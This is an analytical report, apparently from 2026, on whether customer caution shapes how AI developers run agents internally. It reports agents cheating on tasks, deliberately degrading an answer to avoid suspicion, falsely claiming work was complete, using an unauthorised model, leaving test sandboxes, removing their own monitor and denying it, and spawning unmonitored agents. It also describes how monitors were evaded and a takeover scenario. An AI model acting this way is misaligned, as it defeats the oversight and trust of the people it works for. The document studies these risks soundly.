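OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives the break-in and the evidence about Astra under the company's Preparedness Framework as the two reasons for slowing down. The dates support this. The two-week pause followed the discovery of 20 July, and the extra limits on Astra followed the assessment of 7 August. The September pause was triggered when an agent reached the live internet, which OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the training was safe enough to run, had assumed the model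 could not do.

OpenAI writes that these decisions brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what it monitors. Altman explained the first pause by saying that the company had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios also notes that in the same week Anthropic, which had built its business on corporate customers much earlier, said that its own safeguards would make a pause unnecessary. Anthropic later disclosed a partial pause of its own. If corporate customers were behind OpenAI's caution, Anthropic should have felt the pressure first. The obvious difference that August was the recent and very public break-in by OpenAI's own agents.

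Company rules are a weak restraint, though, because the company can change them. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave the team's duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary that deserves some caution. OpenAI introduced its new internal standards the same month, so it is hard to say whether dissolving the team weakened oversight.

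No regulator ordered either pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra, and President Trump said in September that the US was not going to be "putting on brakes". But legal pressure was building. Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI in June, before the break-in, and later asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. In August members of Congress were calling for new measures, including an AI Kill Switch Act, according to an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office. A Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue AI for the week when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A company under such pressure benefits from showing that it can stop by itself, as does one that hopes to sell shares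 to the public in 2027.

Staff may have mattered too. Pachocki had called publicly for the industry to slow down, and safety researchers helped investigate the break-in. Around the end of September, OpenAI fired three safety employees, two of whom had worked on that investigation. They say the company punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, and denies retreating from its safety commitments. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also reports their warning that the firings were having a chilling effect on former colleagues. Whichever account is right, staff who fear for their jobs are less likely to press for another pause.

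OpenAI does not mention customers among its reasons for either training pause, and its account of the break-in counts against the idea that customers' caution had already reached its internal work. Based on later testing, the company believes that the safeguards on the products it was selling in July would have prevented the attack. Its researchers were running a less protected version than customers had. This conflicts with the fourth step of the hopeful argument, which requires the care customers demand to carry over to the developer's own use. Before July, OpenAI had not monitored every internal run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

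Since then, OpenAI has imposed some of its own caution on its customers. It released Astra with monitoring, modelled on its internal system, that can stop a customer's agent in the middle of a long task, and it warned customers that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It plans to reduce the interruptions, so if customers press for any change at all, it will probably be for fewer checks.

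The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that customers had some influence. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users accurately what it had done. A bank's compliance department would ask for much the same things. OpenAI gave up a launch just before its developer conference, on the day Anthropic released a rival model, so the decision carried a real commercial cost. The third step of the argument, that sales affect what developers train, depends on sacrifices of this kind. But Jain did not say that any customer had asked OpenAI to shelve the model, and after three months of embarrassing incidents the company had reason enough to avoid another.

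Jain also said the bar was particularly high for models that OpenAI releases to users. The bar may be lower inside the company, where a model that is not fit to sell may still be useful for research. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing whether its researchers kept using GPT-6.1 Astra after 28 September, and with what permissions.

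## Google and Meta: developers funded mainly by advertising

Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertisers, who want to reach people and have little reason to ask what an AI agent is allowed to do. If cautious business buyers restrain Anthropic and OpenAI, Google and Meta are likely to run their own agents more freely, because they would lose less revenue if such buyers left. The comparison is rough because both companies publish much less about their internal agents than Anthropic and OpenAI do.

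### Who pays

The figures below are for July to September 2026. Alphabet is Google's parent company, and its figures come from ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026), except for the full-year spending plan, which is in TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*. Meta's figures come from its own results (Meta, 2026), except for advertising revenue, which is in EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

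| | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $127.6 billion | $64.6 billion |
| Advertising | $82.0 billion (64%) | $63.1 billion (98%) |
| Cloud services | $30.7 billion (24%) | no separate figure |
| Capital spending in the quarter | $51.4 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Capital spending planned for 2026 | $195–205 billion | $135–145 billion |

None of these revenue lines measures AI sales alone. Google Cloud's revenue includes storage and ordinary computing as well as AI models, and the $1.5 billion that Meta earned outside advertising covers everything else it sells, including headsets.

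Google's dependence on advertising is falling quickly. Infobae's *Alphabet (Google) reduce un 25% el beneficio en el tercer trimestre* (2026) reports that advertising revenue grew 10.6 per cent over the year and Cloud revenue 103 per cent. The article's figures imply that advertising was about 72 per cent of revenue a year earlier and Cloud about 15 per cent. Cloud supplied roughly 62 per cent of the year's increase in revenue.

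Cloud also accounts for a larger share of Google's AI spending than of its revenue. In April, chief executive Sundar Pichai (2026) said in *Cloud Next ‘26* that he expected just over half of the year's investment in machine-learning computing to go to the Cloud business. Some Cloud customers are banks and hospitals, but others are technology companies that rent chips and are unlikely to press Google for approval steps.

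If regulated buyers supplied 20 per cent of Google Cloud's revenue and halved their spending in a boycott, Alphabet would lose about $12 billion a year, or 2.4 per cent of its revenue. The same boycott would reduce Anthropic's revenue by 10 per cent if regulated buyers supplied 20 per cent of its total. Meta would lose only 2.4 per cent of its revenue even if every customer who wasn't an advertiser left.

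Investors probably have more influence than AI buyers currently. Both companies spent more cash than they generated in the quarter, and Alphabet's shares fell by almost 9 per cent in after-hours trading. But investors were worried about disappointing advertising sales and the cost of AI, and a company can respond by having agents do more of its engineers' work. Investors' influence is also limited at Meta. The company plans to issue a new class of non-voting shares, partly to raise money for AI and partly to keep Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, in charge.

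### How much of the code AI writes

In the April post, Pichai wrote that 75 per cent of new code at Google was "AI-generated and approved by engineers". The share was 25 per cent in October 2024 and 50 per cent by autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*.

The figure is a poor measure of autonomy because it counts code only by who wrote it. It would include both suggestions that an engineer accepts line by line and 4,000 lines that an engineer approves in ten minutes after an agent has worked alone for six hours, though the AI would have far more freedom in the second case. Pichai suggests that Google is moving towards the second way of working, with engineers directing "fully autonomous digital task forces". His main example, presumably chosen to be flattering, is a complicated code migration that agents and engineers finished six times faster than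 engineers alone could have a year earlier.

Google's percentage also covers the whole company, including Maps and the advertising systems, so it doesn't measure research automation. Anthropic, whose figure is more than 90 per cent, does little except AI. The gap between the two figures could reflect the kind of code each company writes as much as how freely it uses agents.

The figure for Meta is an internal target. In 2026 the company wants 65 per cent of its engineers to use AI for more than 75 per cent of the code they commit. If all engineers committed the same amount, Meta could meet this target with AI involved in only about 49 per cent of its code (0.65 × 0.75). Using AI for a piece of code also does not necessarily mean that AI wrote it. Meta lists internal efficiencies among the expected returns on its AI spending, and its headcount fell by 15 per cent over the year to September,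 but it does not attribute that fall to AI.

Google has since made stronger claims. The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* relays a report that the Chrome, Ads and Search teams used the company's Gemini 4 Argon model to ship 35 per cent more code with 30 per cent fewer errors. If the 30 per cent refers to total errors, errors per line fell by about 48 per cent. If it refers to errors per line, total errors fell by only about 5 per cent, because the teams shipped more code.

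On the third-quarter earnings call, Pichai also said he expected progress to keep accelerating over the next year "because of RSI" (quoted in Search Engine Journal, *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's prospectus also describes to investors. The two companies have very different customers but describe the same plan, which suggests that neither needs a particular kind of buyer to adopt it.

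None of this shows that Google or Meta gives its agents more freedom than Anthropic or OpenAI does. Judging by the published figures, the developers with the most business revenue seem, if anything, to rely on agents more heavily, perhaps because they have had better coding models. The Decoder, citing Business Insider, reports that Google lets some staff at its research lab, Google DeepMind, use Anthropic's Claude Code.

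### Wrong advice at Meta

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see large amounts of company and user data they were not cleared to see. Futurism, summarising reports by The Information and The Verge, adds that Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

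Meta's spokesperson said that "no user data was mishandled" and that the agent had only answered a question. The spokesperson also said that the employee knew the answer came from a bot and could have avoided the problem by checking it.

That defence is accurate but incomplete, and it exposes a weakness in the assist-only rule that most of G2's interviewees set for regulated decisions. Meta's agent gave advice, and a person carried out the change. An approval step before posting might not have helped either, since the engineer could easily have approved an answer that looked right. An assist-only rule protects against an agent's unauthorised actions, but much less against the harm caused when people trust its wrong advice.

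No outside buyer was involved in this incident, and there is no sign that one influenced Meta's response. A similar problem did lead Amazon's leaders to promise more oversight of AI-assisted code, after changes made with it disrupted the company's online shop, Futurism reports. This supports the idea that a developer will restrain its own agents when their mistakes harm its business. Amazon sells cloud services to many regulated buyers, but Futurism links the new oversight to damage to Amazon's own retail business.

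### One testing firm and four developers

In May 2026, models from Google and Meta entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that were meant to stay inside a simulation. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular, which runs such tests for developers, traced incidents at Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to the same problem. OpenAI said a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the test systems connected to the internet.

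Four developers with quite different sources of income hired the same supplier and encountered the same fault. Anthropic's dependence on business customers did not lead it to notice the open connection before its models used it, and the advertising companies did no better. Constantin fairly considers the episode mostly a failure of supplier management, but each developer was still responsible for what its own model did.

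The companies differed more in what they told the public. Irregular informed them in late July. Anthropic disclosed its incidents that month, and Google was the last of the four to do so, in mid-September. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Google saw no need to disclose the incidents publicly because, it said, its model had stopped before completing the action in all three cases and this was not misalignment.

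Meta has almost no regulated cloud customers, yet it disclosed its incident before Google did. This suggests that such customers have limited influence over Google's conduct, since banks have to watch the risks their suppliers create and any strong influence ought to affect disclosure. But four companies are too few to support a rule about business models, and Anthropic had another reason to be open early, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

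### Google Cloud's influence inside Google

Among developers funded mainly by advertising, the hopeful argument is most likely to hold at Google, because of its cloud business. That business is large and growing fast, and its regulated customers want control over agents. Pichai says customers used to ask whether they could build an agent and now ask how to manage thousands of them. In April Google introduced a platform on which companies can build, govern and monitor agents. Buyers' caution, or at least their need to manage many agents, is clearly affecting what Google sells.

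There is little public sign that cautious business demand affects how Google's own staff use agents. Pichai calls Google "customer zero" because it uses its own products first and then sells what works. His examples include security agents that sort tens of thousands of threat reports a month and have cut the time needed to deal with a threat by more than 90 per cent. In this account, practices spread from Google to its customers, not from customers to Google as the hopeful argument requires.

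Google's engineers still approve all the AI-written code, but they were reviewing each other's code long before AI wrote any of it. Cloud customers' demands therefore aren't needed to explain the practice, even though a bank would require much the same.

Cloud's share of Google's revenue rose from about 15 to 24 per cent in a year, and during part of that year the AI-written share of Google's code rose from 50 to 75 per cent. This timing makes it hard to argue that cloud customers held back internal automation much. It doesn't show that they encouraged it, because better models could explain both increases.

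Google has also released agent features to businesses before consumers. On the October call, Philipp Schindler, its chief business officer, said the company had built them into Gemini Enterprise first and would bring them to Search next. Search advertising supplies about half of Alphabet's revenue, so an agent's mistakes there could cost far more than mistakes in a bank's back office. Marie Haynes, the consultant who wrote the Search Engine Journal article, thinks Google is taking its time with consumer agents because it needs to get them right. If so, relying on advertising can also make a developer cautious, but that caution applies to the public product and does little to limit the agents its engineers use.

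Google could provide better evidence by disclosing whether its researchers' agents run on the platform it sells to banks, with the same logs and permission limits, and whether it added any of those limits because a customer asked for them. Until it does, the most useful outside view of internal practice at Google or Meta is METR's assessment of agents inside four developers, in which both companies took part.

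### Why Meta delayed Muse

Meta held back Muse, a free personal agent that operates apps for its user, for several months before releasing it on 8 September. A week later, Zuckerberg wrote in a post that Meta had used the time for safety testing and security reviews, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He said that developers have natural incentives to take such care, because people will reject agents that don't act as they intend and a company whose model causes harm faces serious legal and financial consequences.

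This is the hopeful argument with consumers and courts in place of banks. The delay supports it, since Meta gave up months in a market where being first matters. But Meta held back the product even though it has hardly any business buyers of AI, so a similar delay at Anthropic or OpenAI is not by itself evidence that business buyers caused it.

The way the delay ended is less encouraging. The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg's decision to pull the trigger on Meta's AI agent* cites three people with knowledge of an August meeting, who said that Zuckerberg feared losing ground to Instinct, a 14-person startup whose agent was becoming popular, and declared Muse ready despite the risks. Two of them said the executives in charge knew that Muse had changed a user's password without permission in a recent test. Meta's spokesperson denies that pressure from Instinct led to the release. Nobody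 disputes that safety concerns caused the delay, so the disagreement is about whether Meta had resolved them or had run out of time.

Within weeks of its release, 1.8 million consumers were using Meta's Muse daily, even though it had given one user's address to a seller without permission.

Zuckerberg's point about liability has stronger support, but liability works slowly. In August Meta agreed to pay up to $18.59 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health, years after it built the products. Advertising revenue rose by 26 per cent in the quarter when Meta recorded much of the cost, so advertisers showed no sign of leaving. Such liability may make Meta more careful with Muse, but it is less likely to affect an agent that only Meta's researchers use, unless the agent harms someone outside the company who can trace the damage and sue.

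In the same post, Zuckerberg came closer to a promise about internal use. He said that Meta devotes most of its computing power to serving people rather than improving its own AI, and suggested that other developers make the same commitment. This commitment restricts Meta relatively little, because the company already needs a great deal of computing power to choose posts and advertisements for 3.6 billion people a day. It also leaves plenty for research. If 70 per cent of this year's capital spending went on serving people, the other 30 per cent would be about $42 billion, more than Anthropic's entire revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Five weeks after the post, Meta told investors that its capacity gave it the flexibility to divide resources between training models, its core business and new products.

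## METR's assessment of agents inside four developers

Outsiders know about developers' internal agents mostly from the developers' own announcements. The main exception is a pilot study by METR, which examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026 and published its findings in May 2026 as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The study helps test the last step of the hopeful argument, that the care customers demand carries over to developers' own use of agents. If it does, agents inside these companies should work under limits at least roughly like those that cautious customers set.

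### Access and editorial terms

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought, the notes a model writes before it answers or acts. Each also shared non-public information about what its models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public details METR could publish. METR then wrote the joint report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. Developers had previously required METR to submit some of its evaluations for approval, so METR was more independent this time.

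METR assessed whole companies rather than single models. Testing a model shows what it can do, but the danger from an internal agent also depends on its permissions and on who monitors it. METR can also reassess a company at regular intervals, whether or not the company has released anything.

The terms of METR's assessment were generous to the companies. Any of them could have left partway through without the public knowing it had taken part. They could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR disclosed only the redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to protect its working relationships. It stands by its conclusions, but its published account is probably a little kinder to the companies than a report from a compulsory inspection would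 have been.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which is understandable in a voluntary exercise. As a result, readers can't use the report to check whether Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses, controls its agents more tightly than Meta, which hardly sells AI to businesses.

### What counts as a rogue deployment

METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Suppose an engineer leaves an agent working overnight to speed up some training software, and the agent uses up its computing allowance. To finish the job, it uses the engineer's access to start a second copy of itself on other machines. If nobody knows the copy is running, it is a rogue deployment, even though the agent was only trying to complete its task.

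METR asked whether internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a deployment like this, and how well it would survive once people started looking for it.

### Means

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. Examples include rewriting an existing program, finding security flaws and making code run faster. In one of the tests, MirrorCode, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code.

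The agents were much worse at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. METR's researcher at Anthropic collected 32 strategies for getting past the company's monitoring, half of them effective. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at identifying the effective ones, according to Rob Wiblin's talk for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *Landmark new METR report* (2026). Wiblin also describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 was given four days, internet access and $5,000, and told to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of its four runs.

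Starting a small rogue deployment takes mostly engineering skill, because an agent can often use whatever computing power its user can. Keeping it going is harder, since the agent has to avoid a serious mistake at every step. If it needed to take 100 steps, and each had an independent 95 per cent chance of going unnoticed, the chance that all of them did would be

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6 per cent

At 99 per cent a step, the chance would be about 37 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real steps are not independent, but the example illustrates how modest improvements in a model could make a rogue deployment much harder to find. METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

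### Motive

METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deceived people, knowingly went beyond what their users intended, or both. The incidents came from developers' public reports, private disclosures to METR and METR's own tests. No rate can be calculated from them because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. In METR's tests, however, at least 16 per cent of the runs that appeared to succeed on the longest tasks involved cheating.

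Agents cheat much more often as tasks get harder. According to 80,000 Hours, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at one programming task once the task was hard enough. Developers report far lower rates in ordinary use. Their researchers probably give agents more tasks near the limit of the agents' abilities than a bank's staff do, so the same model may misbehave more often inside the company that made it.

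In *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, Secure AI Now, an advocacy group that wants such assessments to be compulsory, describes an agent that accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem, then made its own estimate less precise so that the result would not look suspicious. In another incident, which is closer to a rogue deployment, Opus 4.6 was told to use another AI model through a particular account, but the account had run out of credit. The agent noted that the scoring checked only its output, searched online for a free model and used that instead.

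Training probably causes the cheating, because developers reward a model when it appears to have completed a task and so also reward cheating that nobody catches. Presumably every buyer, cautious or not, would object to an agent that falsely reports its work as finished. Yet GPT-5.5 claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of samples in OpenAI's own tests, up from 7 per cent for the model before it. Customers rarely set impossible tasks and may not notice when they do, which could explain why their objections had so little effect. When OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it cited the model's inaccurate reporting to users, so the problem can affect what it sells.

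Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. The motive it documented was to finish a task or appear to finish one. Wiblin describes agents as pursuing "their own independent goals", which goes further than this evidence.

### Opportunity

According to Secure AI Now, agents inside the four companies often had permissions comparable to an employee's, and METR knew of no company that strictly required people to oversee the agents' actions. Several companies relied on automated monitors, which are AI systems that check what other AI systems have done. METR found that these monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality, and that a person could disable or fool them.

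The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where David Rein of METR spent three weeks imagining he was a hostile version of Claude. He got past the monitors with modest effort. He thought that the system was unlikely to catch any one rogue action, but that staff would discover a rogue agent within days, or weeks at most, because it would have to take so many actions to achieve anything.

A real agent would also face an obstacle that Rein did not, because a monitor could read its plans. METR concluded that the companies' most capable models cannot do long chains of reasoning without writing them down. If Anthropic's monitors had been reading Rein's notes, they would have caught him almost immediately. This explains why Secure AI Now can call the monitors easy to defeat while METR says that current models would find it very hard to defeat them. The protection could disappear if models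 learned to reason without writing, or to write reasoning that only looks innocent. The companies told METR that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible.

Anthropic's weaknesses are better known than those of Google, Meta or OpenAI because it let Rein look for them, and it was correcting them as Rein found them. It would be unfair to conclude that the other three companies had fewer.

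METR judged that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It concluded that agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR did not estimate how likely agents were to start a rogue deployment.

Events soon supported METR's warning that the danger would grow. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had already been hacking through other systems unnoticed for two months, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. That is much longer than the days or weeks Rein expected at Anthropic, although the company and circumstances were different.

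### Inside and outside compared

The table lists METR's findings and OpenAI's figures from August alongside customer figures from Anthropic's February study of agents' autonomy and the surveys by HFS Research and G2.

| | Inside developers | Among customers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Research and engineering, including software projects that would take an expert days or weeks | Mostly simple, rules-based work at 60 per cent of large companies, though software engineering is the largest single use |
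| Permissions | Often comparable to an employee's | About 80 per cent of actions come from agents with at least one safeguard |
| Approval | No strict requirement for human oversight that METR knew of | A person involved in at most 73 per cent of actions; 67 per cent of professionals let AI only assist with regulated decisions |
| Unattended work | Nearly 25 hours of agent time for each researcher's eight-hour day at OpenAI | Median Claude Code run of 45 seconds; one run in a thousand lasts over 45 minutes |

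According to these figures, developers give their own agents more freedom in every respect than buyers give theirs. The gap is clearest for regulated decisions, where most buyers require a person's approval, and less clear for software, which is the work that developers' agents mostly do.

The last row exaggerates the difference because OpenAI's figure adds up the time of agents running side by side, while Anthropic's measures single runs in sessions that a person started. Even so, internal runs are probably longer. Anthropic wrote in June that agents could now delegate hours of work to other agents. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the length of its own employees' runs, measured the same way as its customers'.

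A customer's programmers can also give agents all of their own permissions by turning off the approval prompts. Wiblin claims that most people who use agents in tech companies do this, but he gives no figure, and Anthropic's figures on automatic approval make the claim doubtful for Claude Code users in general. Importantly, a bank's administrators can forbid the practice for everyone, whereas METR knew of no comparably strict rule at the developers.

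### What approval is worth

Customers' approval rules may protect them less than the table suggests. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code's users accepted about 93 per cent of its permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports a more direct test in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In the study, 1,053 paid testers worked through a session in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary prompt. Only 13.6 per cent of them refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, so human review let through nearly eight times as many.

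Anthropic published the study in support of its own product, and the testers had less to lose than a bank's programmers would. The study also does not apply to a credit officer who reads a draft loan decision and answers for it. But for coding, it suggests that a company that makes its programmers approve every command may be less protected than one that uses a good automatic check.

Members of the Claude Code team said in July that almost everyone at Anthropic used auto mode. In August the company made it the default for individual subscribers and for its Team plan. It did not include Enterprise, the plan for large organisations, perhaps because it expected its biggest customers to want more say over the setting. That is some evidence that buyers' caution affects how Anthropic sells its agents. But the practice spread from the developer to its customers, as it did at Google.

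Even a good filter also lets many dangerous commands through when a company runs a very large number of agents. Suppose each agent issues 500 commands a day and one command in 100,000 is dangerous. A customer with 50 agents, whose staff miss 86 per cent of dangerous commands, would let one through about every five days. A developer with 30,000 agents, roughly the number doing research and engineering at Anthropic in August, would let through about 16 a day, even with a filter that misses only 11 per cent. The rate of dangerous commands is invented, but the comparison holds for any rate shared by both companies.

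### Expert staff and automated monitors

A developer could fairly argue that its engineers understand agents better than a typical customer does and are more likely to notice when one goes wrong, but even they can read only so much. According to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing that the speed and volume of agents' work often make detailed human supervision impossible.

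Some developers are probably stricter than most of their customers in monitoring agents. They use a second AI system to review what the agents did, whereas most companies lack even a mature system for governing agents.

However, the monitors do not cover everything. rud.is (2026), a security blog, describes an incident from Anthropic's August risk report in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that ran without permission checks and outside the monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff found out only because of the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

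Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that it has also extended monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents and is building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. These resemble the administrators' rules that Anthropic already sells to banks. Developers and cautious buyers are therefore becoming more alike in how they control agents, but Anthropic presents the changes as a response to incidents involving its own models.

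One security rule fits the hopeful argument better. Wiblin says that by May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to a model's weights. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule but may not have introduced it, and Meta had none that he knew of. The two developers that depend most on selling AI were ahead of the two that depend on advertising. But the rule protects the weights from thieves as well as from agents, and developers that depend on selling access to their models have the most to lose from theft.

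### The weeks before release

Comparing developers' use of agents with their customers' use is misleading when the two groups do not have the same model. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks or more before its announcement, when no customer's rules could apply to it. Maheshwari and colleagues explain that developers use these weeks or months for safety testing as well as for their own work, so the delay is partly a precaution.

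A delay of a given length now covers more progress than it used to. At the faster pace METR found at Anthropic, six weeks brings as much improvement as about 11 weeks did before October 2025.

Some models never reach customers. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not intend to release Model 2, an internal model that seemed more powerful than Mythos. Anthropic had not run all its pre-release tests on Model 2, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

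Buyers' caution could even widen this gap. If regulated buyers insist on more testing before they accept a new model, and the developer uses the model in the meantime, the model spends longer working only under the developer's rules. Impatient customers shorten that time by pressing the developer to release sooner.

Regulators have more influence than buyers during this period. Maheshwari and colleagues, who studied the rules in detail, say the transparency laws in California, New York and the European Union all require developers to plan for and report on the risks of internal use, though Wiblin says these laws apply only once a model is on sale.

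### The planned repeat

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but it does not seem to have published a second four-company report by the end of November. Since the summer, it has mostly examined one company at a time, sometimes with much deeper access and often with less control over what it can publish.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's own document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. METR's later study of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research drew on internal data and about 15 staff interviews. But Anthropic could redact anything, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

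One finding from that study makes the gap between developers and customers look smaller. Staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people and less through fully autonomous work, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

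METR estimated in October that monitoring at OpenAI covered 75 to 94 per cent of internal agent traffic on the more capable models, according to The Insider's *Исследователи нашли в системе мониторинга OpenAI уязвимость*, a Russian article based on a Reuters report.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic gave six METR researchers the same access as employees, but a security executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* considered six far too few to audit a frontier developer. Anthropic's first official embedded evaluator is the consultancy Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of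 commercial tie in an open letter.

To learn whether customers affect how developers use agents internally, METR would have to ask each developer the same questions about permissions, approval and monitoring, and publish the answers by company. It would also have to ask when each rule began and why. More access at a single company will not show whether customers make a difference. The four companies' customers differ enough for the answers to be informative, but the companies would have to agree to the kind of comparison that METR avoided in its pilot.

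## Do the gravest risks start inside developers?

Developers give their own agents more freedom than customers give theirs, but this matters for catastrophic risk only if a catastrophe could begin with a developer's own agents. Stix and colleagues make the fullest case that it could, in Apollo Research's 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors*. In one of their two scenarios, an AI system doing research inside a developer escapes human control. In the other, a few people use such a system to gain power over everyone else.

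### An internal agent that escapes control

The first scenario starts with misalignment, in which a system's goals differ from those its developers intended. Developers may reward the wrong behavior by mistake, such as cheating they fail to detect. A system may also behave well in training and badly afterwards, because real work differs from the training tasks. Stix and colleagues add a more speculative reason, instrumental convergence. Almost any long and difficult goal is easier to reach with more computing power and fewer interruptions, so a system that becomes good at long projects may also tend to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The argument doesn't require the system to want power or fear anything.

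The next step is scheming, in which a system secretly pursues such a goal while appearing to behave as intended, so a system that schemes well would pass its safety tests.

Stix and colleagues then imagine a developer giving an AI system the broad task of improving AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to a third, so the developer gives it more computing power and a larger share of the work. Ethics reviews, legal checks and attempts to change its goal slow it down. Whenever it evades one of these and finishes sooner, the developer rewards the result and unknowingly reinforces the evasion. Eventually the system may hide copies of itself, alter the monitors or sabotage safety research. By the time anyone notices, millions of copies may be running at the company and its partners, and staff may be unable to regain control.

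Faster research would make all this harder to catch. Stix and colleagues illustrate the speed with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power a developer needs to train a model to a given standard. They assume that efficiency triples each year and that an AI system raises this to a ninefold improvement. The time *t* needed for a year's progress at the old pace is then given by

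9^*t* = 3, so *t* = ½

or six months. They call this tripling the rate, but research is only going twice as fast. At three times the speed, efficiency would improve 27-fold in a year. On that reading, their hypothetical company is close to the 1.9-fold speed-up METR found at Anthropic, although METR measured benchmark scores rather than algorithmic efficiency.

### Which steps the events of 2026 support

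The early steps have held up well. In 2025 Stix and colleagues had no public evidence of what internal systems could access, and METR has since found agents with permissions comparable to an employee's. Stix and colleagues also predicted that developers would discover dangerous behaviour by using their systems rather than by testing them first, which is how OpenAI learned of the failures in its long-horizon model. Agents have also interfered with monitoring, most clearly when a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor and denied it.

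The later steps remain conjecture. An agent that cheats to complete a task, as some did in METR's tests, isn't necessarily pursuing a goal that outlasts the task. Nobody has shown an agent shaping its successors to share its aims, and OpenAI's staff stopped the training run that reached the internet, though it took them hours.

Not finding a model that schemes successfully is only weak reassurance, because such a model would be hard to detect. But the evidence has some value while monitors can still read the models' longer reasoning.

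Stix and colleagues predicted that developers might release fewer models externally, and that revenue from selling AI might come to seem small compared with the gains from using it internally. Developers have mostly not cut back on releases so far. Anthropic has kept at least one model to itself, but both it and OpenAI released new flagship models in the autumn and sold far more than a year earlier. They need the revenue to pay for computing power.

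Cautious customers could affect only the start of this scenario. If banks complain about agents that cheat, the developer has a reason to stop rewarding cheating, and the correction would carry over to internal use of the same model. Customers have no say over which computers an internal agent can reach or how soon a more capable agent replaces it.

### A few people with a very capable system

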